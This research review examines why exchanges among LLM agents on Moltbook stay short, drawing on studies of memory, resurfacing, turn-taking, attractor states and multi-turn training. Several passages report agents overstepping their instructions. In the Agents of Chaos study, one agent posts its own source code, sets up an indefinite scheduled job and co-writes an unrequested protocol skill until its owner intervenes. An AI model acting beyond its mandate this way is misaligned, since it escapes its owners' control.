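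The thread shares the context window with much other material. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* measured the input of one representative OpenClaw agent in February. General instructions, tool descriptions, configuration files and Moltbook data came to about 25,300 tokens before the agent had read any posts. A 200-token post makes up less than 0.8% of that text, and according to the paper, social content has to compete for the remaining capacity. But plenty of capacity remains, since the fixed material and a typical thread together come to about 26,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of what a heartbeat with full history takes. The thread therefore fits in the window, though its small share of the text may weaken its influence on the model.

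The size of an agent's context window could matter in a few situations. The 3,504 busiest posts in Ayan's data average about 1,700 comments each, or 115,000 words per post if the comments are of normal length. Keeping about 170 ordinary threads in view would also use 100,000 tokens. When a long session fills the window, the scaffold compresses older text, which can cause records to be lost.

The software sets a much tighter limit. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reports that Moltbook agents receive at most 4,000 characters from any one command. By the third week, the average comment in Chen and colleagues' data had 518 characters, so fewer than eight comments of that length would fit. A thread of ten comments could therefore be cut short before it reached the model, even with most of the context window unused.

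Lost records are a more plausible cause of most missing replies. What an OpenClaw agent reads on Moltbook is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* calls the result "goldfish-horizon cognition" and uses it to explain why so few threads go deep. However, the paper infers this from the software's design and does not compare agents that keep notes with agents that don't. It also assumes that the session ends with each heartbeat, which is not the default in OpenClaw's later documentation.

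Researchers who simulate social networks usually have to supply the agents' memory themselves. The simulator in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper on simulated voters, restores an agent's recent history each time the agent returns, because the model keeps nothing between calls.

### Finding an old thread and replying to it

Eziz proposed testing memory aids, thread summaries and explicit prompts to return. In October 2026, Wan, Ma and colleagues published the most direct test so far, *Finding Is Not Returning, Returning Is Not Reconstructing*. They used Microsoft Copilot to write 30 scenarios about technical problems, everyday life, opinions and entertainment. In each one, an agent talks with another participant in a thread, and five rounds of unrelated activity follow. The researchers then freeze the scene, which now contains the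 old thread and nine distractors.

They gave separate copies of the frozen scene to the model for three tasks:

- Finding: the prompt asks the model to pick out the relevant earlier thread, or none.
- Returning: the model can act as it likes, and the researchers count a reply in the old thread as a return. Nothing tells it to go back there.
- Reconstructing: the prompt tells the model to continue the old conversation, and Copilot scores the result for continuity.

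The researchers also varied what the model received. With memory on, the prompt included the full history of the old thread and recent messages from threads where the agent had posted. With resurfacing on, the agent got a notification about the old thread, and the thread moved to the top of the list.

In the finding task, the six models picked the right thread in 13.3% to 53.3% of trials without resurfacing. The lowest score is close to the 10% expected from random picking. With resurfacing, every model picked the right thread every time. This is an easy test because the notification points to the answer, but it confirms that the models noticed the notification.

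Models that noticed the old thread rarely replied in it. The table shows how often each model replied there without being told to.

| Model | Neither | Resurfacing only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 7.1% | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-FlashX | 3.3% | 0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.7% | 21.4% | 70.4% | 57.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 7.7% | 15.4% | 42.3% | 50.0% |
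| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 5.0% | 43.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| All trials together | 3.0% | 11.1% | 47.2% | 48.5% |

Across all trials, memory alone raised the reply rate by 44 percentage points and resurfacing alone raised it by 8. Resurfacing added about one point when memory was on. The gain from memory was statistically significant in each of the six models after the researchers corrected for running six tests.

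This result is weak evidence against Eziz's advice to work on resurfacing before memory, because the experiment keeps all ten threads in view and a notification only makes one of them more prominent. On Moltbook, an old thread may be missing from the feed, in which case the model sees it only if notified. The memory condition also partly serves as a notification, because it shows the model the full text of the old conversation.

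The experiment also did not test the effect of telling agents to reply. Moltbook's March redesign showed agents the activity on their posts and told them to answer it, while Wan and colleagues' agents got a notification but no instruction to reply. Reply rates of 0% to 21.4% in the experiment suggest that a notification alone would have drawn few replies on Moltbook too, at least from agents with no history in their prompt.

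### Memory of the wrong threads

To test whether memory works by reminding the agent of its conversation, Wan and colleagues filled the memory block with messages from the distractor threads instead and left resurfacing off. The models still replied in the old thread in 33.3% to 60.7% of trials, far more often than with no memory. Four of the six models replied there more often with the wrong memories than with the right ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

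So the reply rate may have risen because a block of past messages on any subject makes a reply a more likely next action than a new post or no action, and not because the content was relevant.

That can't fully explain the results, though. An agent that replied in every trial and chose among the ten threads at random would reply in the old one 10% of the time. The observed rates were 33% and above, so the models must have had some other reason to reply there, perhaps because the thread's latest message was addressed to them. Counting the replies in the other nine threads would show whether memory made the models more talkative in general or more likely to reply in this thread in particular.

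The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the control. They meant to keep the two kinds of memory block within 5% of each other in length, but the lengths differ by 15% to 22%. The blocks also differ in their headings and in how many threads and speakers they contain. A cleaner version would use three blocks of identical length and format, one with text from the old thread, one with text from other threads, and one with text that isn't conversation.

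The practical lesson for agent owners is similar under either reading. Starting a fresh session for every heartbeat removes both relevant and irrelevant history, and the models in this experiment hardly ever returned to a thread when they had neither.

Each percentage in the table rests on only 20 to 30 trials, and Qwen3.5 lost up to a third of its trials in some conditions because calls to the model failed. A model that never replied in 30 trials could still have a true reply rate of about 10%. The gap between no memory and memory is too large for the small samples to matter, but the ranking of the models could easily change in a repeat. All 30 scenarios also have the same length of interruption and come from the same program, so they cover only a narrow range of what happens on a forum.

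### Memory and coherence

Continuations had lower average coherence scores with memory than without it in all six models, though the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5. Copilot scored coherence from 0 to 3, where 1 means that a reply mentions the topic, 2 that it uses at least one specific earlier detail, and 3 that it continues the discussion naturally. Average scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.89 with memory and from 1.77 to 2.24 without it.

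This is weak evidence that memory is useless for coherence, because the prompt for the version without memory still contained the thread's title, its topic and the latest reply. A model can get a 2 by picking up a detail from that reply, which leaves little room for memory to improve the score.

Another control supports this conclusion. When the researchers supplied the full conversation as a reference condition, average scores were between 1.59 and 2.03, no better overall than without memory. Either a good continuation needed only the latest reply, or Copilot's scores missed the difference. Copilot had also written the scenarios, and comparing its scores with human ratings would show how far they can be trusted. A fairer test would use conversations in which the right answer depends on something said much earlier, such as a constraint one participant mentioned in the second message.

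### Scaffolds that keep track of unfinished business

An agent that intends to answer a reply has to remember to do so when the reply arrives. Psychologists call this prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it with a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model has to continue an everyday activity and decide whether any of its postponed tasks is due, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the model checks a hidden channel, such as the clock or its email.

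The main score penalizes both missed tasks and badly timed ones. If TP is the number of tasks done at the right time, FP the number of actions taken when they were not due, and FN the number of tasks missed, then

score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A model that does six of ten tasks on time, misses four and takes two actions at the wrong time scores 12/18, or 67%. The table gives averages for eight models and the total number of wrongly timed actions.

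| Scaffold | Average score | Wrongly timed actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 |
| To-do list that the model updates at every step | 62.8% | 134 |
| Reminders that the model can switch on | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic reminder every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Automatic reminder every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

The reminders prompt the model to consider checking the hidden channels. Automatic reminders more than doubled the number of wrongly timed actions and lowered the average score. Waking agents more often to fix short exchanges is therefore risky, since some of the extra activity may be replies that nobody needed.

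Optional reminders come out ahead only because of one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% with no scaffold, 64.1% with optional reminders and 65.0% with the to-do list. The list improved the scores of six of the eight models but lowered those of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large. It also didn't help with tasks announced on an earlier day, which are the closest match to an old thread. Models completed 37.5% of those tasks with the list and 44.6% without it, a difference of only four cases out of 56.

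*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that stores each intention with its goal, the condition for acting on it and the messages that gave rise to it. When something new happens, the scaffold has the model choose between acting, looking for more information and waiting. After a one-time action, it deletes the intention so that the agent doesn't repeat the action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later message about revisions is related to the request, but the agent should act only when the approval notice arrives.

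With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this scaffold raised the PM-Bench score from 52% to 76% and cut the false-alarm rate from 0.23 to 0.10. Ordinary memory systems, which retrieve related text from the past, did less well. With Claude Haiku, the smaller model in the comparison, five of these systems scored between 47% and 52%, compared with 46% without memory, and all five raised the false-alarm rate. Like the memories of unrelated threads in Wan and colleagues' experiment, the retrieved text seems to have made the model act more often without helping it recognize when to act.

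Neither test includes a forum. An intention such as "answer A when A replies" would fit the scaffold's format, but it still needs testing on threads.

Other scaffolds track what a conversation has yet to settle. Gershman (2026), in *Classic AI as Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents*, simulated a business lunch and a hotel check-in. A controlling program determines what each scene normally requires, such as ordering, eating and paying, and keeps every open item on record until someone deals with it. In six runs with the full scaffold, no scene had a major failure. All six runs with a bare prompt failed, as did all six in which the agents had memories, goals and plans but no record of open items. In the lunch with the bare prompt, the agents negotiated delivery terms and exclusivity in detail but never ordered food.

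A difference of none against six is hard to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. The scoring is a greater weakness, because Gershman judged the scenes with help from a model and without independent raters, and the failures that counted were largely those the scaffold is designed to prevent. The program also told the agents when to act in every version, so the experiment tested whether they could finish a conversation rather than whether they would return to one. The method is also expensive. Complete lunch scenes took between 221 and 523 model calls, with the full scaffold at the high end, and few owners would pay for that many on a Moltbook thread.

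### Agents that decide when to speak

In a group chat, an agent also has to judge whether a message calls for an answer from it. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent that makes this decision repeatedly and had it play in 21 games of Mafia, in which players use a shared chat to work out who is secretly on the opposing side. In response to one prompt, the model decides whether to send a message now or wait. If it decides to send one, it writes the message in response to a second prompt.

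The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages in each daytime phase, and human players sent 4.54. The numbers are close partly because the scaffold prompts the agent to talk more when it falls below its share of the messages and to hold back when it goes above. Still, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even in 2025, kept participating in a long group conversation when the software prompted it often enough and kept the chat in its context. Between heartbeats, an agent on Moltbook has neither the prompts nor the chat in its context, and it also has no game to win.

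Other designs decide when an agent speaks based on what it has to say. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), the model writes private thoughts during the conversation, and the agent speaks when a thought seems worth voicing. People who tried it rated its turn-taking as more appropriate than that of earlier systems. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, adapted the method to Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia. Their scaffold asks for new thoughts after every message and after ten seconds of silence, which prompts the agents to restart a stalled discussion. The model rates each thought from 1 to 5. To be voiced, a thought must score at least 4.0 when anyone may speak and at least 4.3 when someone else should answer. The agent always speaks on its own turn.

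Ten people watched 60 recorded games. Half used the new scaffold, and half used a simpler one that mostly left speaking to chance when nobody in particular was due to answer. The new scaffold got higher average ratings on all six questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people said the simpler version felt more natural, three chose the new one and three saw no difference.

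Their most common complaint about the new scaffold was that players ignored direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues think the software was too slow, since each decision took five model calls instead of two and the conversation had often moved on by the time it finished. The game's limit of four messages a day may also have contributed. If they are right about the delay, these agents' failure to reply had nothing to do with memory, and the rule that they must always answer when addressed did not help.

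Models that react to every message tend to have the opposite fault and interrupt groups too often. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to developers training models as if every prompt deserved a response. The researchers used 16,000 synthetic group conversations to teach models when to stay silent, but the models then missed about half of the turns on which they should have spoken. Further training that penalized missed turns more heavily reduced this to about a fifth. Another language model wrote the transcripts that define the "right" turns, so people might choose different ones. Even so, how much language models say in groups evidently depends heavily on what triggers them and what their training rewards, rather than on a fixed tendency towards silence.

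Of these experiments, the one by Chakraborty and colleagues most closely resembles a forum. They added agents to students' discussions, and human comments rather than a timer prompted the agents. The experiment ran for four days, with 221 participants in nine threads, and people could post whenever they liked. In threads without agents, 63% of participants never got a reply. With agents, the share was 27%, or 21% if the agents had personas. The agents' own comments account for at least part of that drop. The figures count replies to people, so they do not show whether an agent would return to answer another agent.

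## Conversations in which each agent is given a turn

Many experiments use no feed and instead give each agent a turn to speak. The agent is then running, has the conversation in its context window and has been told that it may reply. If agents still stopped replying under these conditions, the model itself would be the likely cause. In most cases they keep replying, and some continue long after they have run out of things to say.

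### Four turns in a forum thread

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) tested how models respond when someone challenges a forum post. In their four-turn test, they prompted the model with a Moltbook post and the conversation so far, said it was the model's turn, and asked for the next message. The model could decline by writing a specified marker instead.

The researchers sorted the outputs into substantive replies, brief acknowledgments such as "thanks" or "noted", and no response. They counted the first two as engagement.

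| Model | Conversations | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 | 60.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5,000 | 57.8% | 46.2% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,000 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,000 | 72.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1,354 | 87.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.9% |

Only gpt-oss-20B became clearly less responsive over the four turns. Even its lowest rate, 36.4%, is several times the share of Moltbook comments that get a reply. The comparison is loose because every challenge used had already drawn a reply on the forum, and such challenges may be easier to answer than the average comment.

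The percentages also don't show how many conversations had a response at every turn. Qwen 2.5 responded in 72.5% of conversations at the first turn and 99.4% at the second, so in at least 26.9% of them it stayed silent at first and then responded. Claude's steady rate would mean it responded at every turn in more than half of its conversations if it answered the same 58% each time, but in only about 12% if it decided independently at each turn (0.603 × 0.583 × 0.583 × 0.580).

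Llama's rate of about 100% can't rise further, and Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Some of its apparent replies may be refusals. In another experiment, they told Llama to decline, then checked ten outputs that their classifier had counted as substantive replies. Five were refusals with an explanation.

The prompt strongly affects how often a model responds. In single-reply tests, none of six models declined when the instructions required an answer, and all declined at least 93% of the time when the instructions told them to decline. With neither instruction, Claude declined 51.5% of challenges. When the researchers changed only the name of the community in the prompt, Claude's rate of silence ranged from 42.7% for a Moltbook community about AI to 97.7% for Reddit's Showerthoughts. The 58% in the four-turn test is therefore specific to the prompt used.

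### Leaving by choice

An agent that can continue also has to decide when to stop. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Sotopia, a role-play environment in which two agents each have a character and a private goal. For example, one may want to buy something cheaply while the other wants to sell it for a high price. At each turn, an agent can speak, act, do nothing or leave. The instructions allow it to leave if it has achieved its goal, feels uncomfortable, loses patience or has another reason.

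The researchers compared ordinary chat with a method they call tool-mediated interaction. Developers train models to work through long tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, and reasoning about each result. The new method puts conversation in that format, so each thing the agent says or does is a tool call and the partner's response is the tool's result. The model also keeps its private reasoning from earlier turns, which ordinary chat discards.

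Each column below covers 420 conversations from the hardest set of Sotopia scenarios. In both formats, the model reasoned before each action.

| | Qwen3.8-Flash, chat | Qwen3.8-Flash, tool format | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat | DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left by choice | 52.4% | 77.9% | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| Conversation hit the turn limit | 24.0% | 3.1% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
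| Agent's turns per conversation | 6.86 | 5.80 | 6.35 | 6.14 |
| Goal score (out of 10) | 8.19 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |

The tool format made both models leave conversations more often and run out of turns less often. Conversations became about 15% shorter for Qwen and 3% shorter for DeepSeek, while goal scores rose. How often a model leaves therefore depends partly on the format of the conversation, even when the goal and the permitted actions stay the same.

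Keeping the earlier reasoning does not by itself explain the higher scores. When the researchers kept it in ordinary chat with Qwen, the goal score was 8.01, slightly below the 8.19 without it. They did not report exits for that version, so retained reasoning may still affect when agents leave.

### When an early exit is good judgement

Leaving is sensible when an agent has what it wanted or can't get it, because another message would not improve the outcome. Higher goal scores suggest that the additional exits in Sotopia mostly did little harm. But the exit figures count agents that left after succeeding together with agents that gave up, and another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the scores.

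Two scenes show how leaving a conversation too soon can lead to a worse result. In the first, a buyer hoped to pay about $14 for some tile. In ordinary chat, two Qwen buyers opened with a lower offer, and both conversations ended in withdrawal with a goal score of 3. In the tool format, ten buyers across the two models also opened low, but all ten then raised their offer or accepted a higher price. They bought the tile for $14.50 to $16, with average goal scores of at least 8. A few more messages could probably have rescued the two failed sales.

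In the second scene, an agent invited another on a weekend trip. The invitation failed in every conversation, but the agents often still agreed on a later trip. Qwen did so in 13 of 15 conversations in the tool format and 6 of 15 in chat, and DeepSeek did so in 9 and 6, respectively. The researchers chose these two roles out of 28 because the tool format helped most in them, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

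A direct test would be to copy a conversation at the moment an agent decides to leave, end one copy and make the agent continue in the other. If continuing rarely produced a better outcome, the decisions to leave would show good judgement. Chen, Lin and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that the content of a conversation affects whether a model leaves it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes conversations between the model and 850 simulated users. Claude could end any of these conversations. It most often ended those with harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content, and rarely ended those about coding or legal questions.

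Whether it makes sense for an agent to leave an exchange also depends on its goal. A Sotopia agent can't buy the tile without hearing the seller's answer. A forum agent whose checklist tells it to comment on interesting posts has finished after one comment, so by its own instructions it is right to leave, even though the thread may still contain an unanswered objection. Every agent can therefore judge well when to leave and the forum's errors can still go uncorrected, unless the agents' goals include finding out how others respond.

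### Conversations that drift

Anthropic also connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In at least 90% of them, the two copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual themes, and many of the conversations ended in emoji or blank messages. One transcript contains the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend towards from different starting points.

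When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and usually before the emoji or blank messages appeared. Much of the strange material therefore appeared because the software kept prompting the models for messages after the conversation had reached a natural end, and a blank message was the closest they could get to not replying.

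Having a task does not always prevent the drift. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. It found that newer models drifted towards different endings.

| Model | Typical ending | Share of conversations |
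|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Celebratory affirmations, infinity symbols and emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation, so it was a feature of particular models and not an inevitable result of two models talking. The conversations still lacked direction. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but abandoned it within a few turns. In one transcript, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised that if another symbol came, it would "let it be the last word", but when the other replied, the first answered with a turtle emoji.

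Other companies' models also develop recognisable habits in long conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent arguing for and one against, then compared embeddings of the final messages. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages started out similar to those of other models and gradually became distinctive. The same happened when neither agent had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each shifted towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

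One of the paper's main statistics is weaker than it looks. To show that each model has its own end region, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between the final messages of model A and those of its nearest neighbour B by the spread of A's own messages. They treat any result above 1 as separation. But if W(A) and W(B) are the two spreads and D is the distance between the two centres, the score equals

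1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A).

The score can never be below 1. Two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models in the paper score below 2. The better evidence is that the paths separate over time in the plots and that repeated runs end in similar places.

Anthropic saw a comparable drift outside the laboratory, in the overnight chats Alexander recalled between its vending-machine agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) includes an excerpt in which the supervising agent, Seymour Cash, announces an "ultimate final achievement" and the shopkeeper, Claudius, answers with an "ultimate final confirmation". Both mention 12 hours and 47 minutes, which could be the length of the chat or of the sales drive they were celebrating.

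These agents had a business to run, sales targets and stored notes, but their conversations still drifted off the subject. Anthropic had provided tools for notes in the first phase because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window. Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic eventually curbed the overnight chats with more forceful prompts.

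### Agents that keep answering each other

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord, describes deliberate attempts to start an endless exchange. The idea came from an accident in which two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

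The researchers then tried to produce a real loop between two agents, Ash and Flux. In one attempt, someone asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin. Ash identified the mistake but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

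Another attempt succeeded, in which the researchers told both agents to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. During the exchange, the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work and wrote it up as a skill, though nobody had asked for one. The owner had to intervene to stop the conversation.

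The exchange used only sixty thousand tokens over nine days, or about 6,700 a day. That total is less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with full history, though the count may leave out text that the agents reread before each reply. Two agents that checked for messages and had an instruction to answer them sustained a far longer exchange than almost any on Moltbook.

An agent may also be unable to stop when it has decided to. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Its scaffold gave it no way to mute a channel, so each incoming message started the model, which produced a reply.

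*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) paired one agent as counsellor with another as patient in artificial counselling conversations. Both agents had the complete conversation, yet they often failed to recognise a natural stopping point, and the patient sometimes slipped into the counsellor's role. Poor memory therefore does not fully explain such failures.

*Echoing* (2025) measured a similar loss of role in more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. In the sales settings, an agent dropped its role and mirrored its partner in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, and the risk was higher in longer conversations. Requiring agents to state their role at every turn reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A language model identified the cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Such mirroring would be worse for error correction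 than silence, because a critic that ends up repeating its partner appears to have been persuaded.

Some endless loops are ordinary programming errors. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without a proper limit. It found confirmed faults in 47 projects, or 0.7%. Some arose when a program kept asking a model for a plan until it got an answer it could read, and others when one agent's message triggered another. These faults could make a program run forever, but the search did not measure how often that happens. A maximum number of turns would stop most such loops, but it would also cut off any useful discussion that reached the limit.

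### From an assigned turn to an open feed

Even small models can evidently produce a second, fourth or thirtieth message when the software prompts them for one, so Moltbook's short threads can't be due to a simple inability to continue. The later messages aren't necessarily good, however. The four-turn test counts "Noted" as engagement, and two agents exchanging emoji still take every turn.

A rough calculation suggests that most Moltbook agents that don't reply under their own posts never get a turn to do so. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the post's author commented in 8.6% of threads with comments. If authors would reply 58% of the time when they had the thread in view and a prompt to reply, as Claude did in the four-turn test, then they would have had that chance in only about 15% of these threads (8.6 / 58). In the other 85%, the agent would not have been running, the thread would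 not have reached it, or nothing would have told it to answer. The true figure could be quite different, since Moltbook's agents run on many models, some accounts are scripts and plenty of comments don't deserve an answer.

The calculation also assumes that an agent would be as willing to reply in a feed as in the test. In the test, the agent was given one thread and could only reply or decline. In a feed, it could also comment on a newer post or write its own. Wan and colleagues' experiment offered other threads, and models replied in the old one in fewer than half of the trials, even with memory and a notification. Those trials used different models and conversations, so the difference from 58% can't be attributed to the additional options alone.

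Researchers could test how having other options affects whether models reply by giving the same models the same unanswered comment in three versions of a prompt. The first would allow only a reply or silence, the second would add nine other threads, and the third would also let the model write a new post. If replies fell sharply between the first version and the others, that would mean the models can continue the conversation but choose other options when they have them.

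## Whether training on single replies explains short exchanges

An agent that can see a thread and is free to reply may still prefer posting a finished comment to continuing the conversation. The training explanation is that preference training mostly scores one reply at a time, which favours complete answers over questions and partial contributions, and that this habit carries over to forums. There is strong evidence that models answer too early, but much weaker evidence that single-reply scoring causes this or shortens forum threads.

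### Scoring a reply and scoring a conversation

Developers commonly fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write replies that the second one scores highly. The prompt may contain a long conversation, but the score covers only the next reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives a model little reason to ask users what they want.

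Suppose a user asks for a program but leaves out a detail that has more than one reasonable answer. The model can guess and write the program, or ask about the detail. A rater who sees only the reply might give the finished program 7 points out of 10 and the question 4.

We could instead score the whole conversation, giving 10 points for a working program at the end and subtracting 1 for each extra exchange. A correct guess, which happens half the time, earns 10 points. After a wrong guess, the user has to correct the model. If the model then succeeds only 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average. Suppose that a model that asks first succeeds 95% of the time after one extra exchange.

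- Immediate answer: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5
- Clarifying question: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

The question now ranks higher. But if the model could guess the missing detail correctly more than 70% of the time, the immediate answer would rank higher under both methods. A reward for the whole conversation therefore favours questions only when the missing detail is hard to guess.

CollabLLM estimates the conversation's score by having another language model simulate the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a rating of how interactive the conversation was.

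Wu and colleagues show how the choice of reward affects which reply scores higher when a user requests code that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gave code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences. A model that judged helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored slightly higher when efficiency and interactivity were added, and much higher when two or three further turns were simulated.

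Scoring single replies can still favour questions if the scorer values them. The problem may lie partly in what raters reward, and not only in how many later turns the reward covers.

It is also uncertain how well this account describes current training. Wu and colleagues infer the problem from published methods, not from companies' records. Developers also train current models on long tasks with tools, the practice behind the tool-call format that Chen, Lin and colleagues tested. But in those tasks the models mostly run searches and commands rather than talk with a partner who can object.

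### What conversation rewards changed

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with conversation rewards. On difficult maths problems, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 12.5%. On coding tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% with prompting.

The best evidence that the reward's time span matters comes from a document-editing experiment. Wu and colleagues trained versions of a small model on rewards that covered only the immediate reply or extended one, two or three turns ahead. The versions trained on the longer spans produced better documents with less text, even when the immediate reward had the same components. The experiment covered only one model and one task, with simulated users.

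Training on coding also made the model better at recognising ambiguity in other tasks, but more likely to ask needless questions. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama and 15.4% for GPT-4o. It also asked about 27.7% of clear questions, up from 9.6%.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". These rewards are meant to improve outcomes, not prolong conversations, so an agent trained this way might ask one good question and then finish sooner.

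### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when models answer before they have all the information. They split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the model learns about the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and may then build on that answer instead of starting again.

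Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Wording doesn't explain the loss, since models that received all the pieces at once as a list kept 95% of their original performance. Two models became unreliable even when the instruction came in two pieces, so the problem doesn't require a long conversation.

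Laban and colleagues also compared good and bad runs of the same conversation. A model's score in its best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs grew by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but success depended much more on how the conversation went. The researchers identified early answers, unsupported assumptions and long replies among the causes. They did not vary how the models were trained, so the experiment cannot show whether training produced these habits.

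A model's own earlier replies account for part of the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed conversations from the same benchmark but replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the task. On tasks graded right or wrong, the change turned 51% of failed conversations into successes but 15% of successful ones into failures. Earlier replies can therefore mislead a model, but they can also contain work it needs.

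### How newer models perform

Newer models lose less accuracy when a task arrives in pieces, though estimates of the improvement vary. When Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

In the tests by Li, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original 2025 study, so the newer set-up produces smaller losses even for the same model, and comparing Luna's loss directly with the 2025 results would be misleading. In the newer set-up, Luna's loss is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's.

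Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on four of the tasks in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. Its average score fell from about 91% to 48.5%, a larger relative loss than the much older GPT-4o-mini's. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones, which could explain part of that decline.

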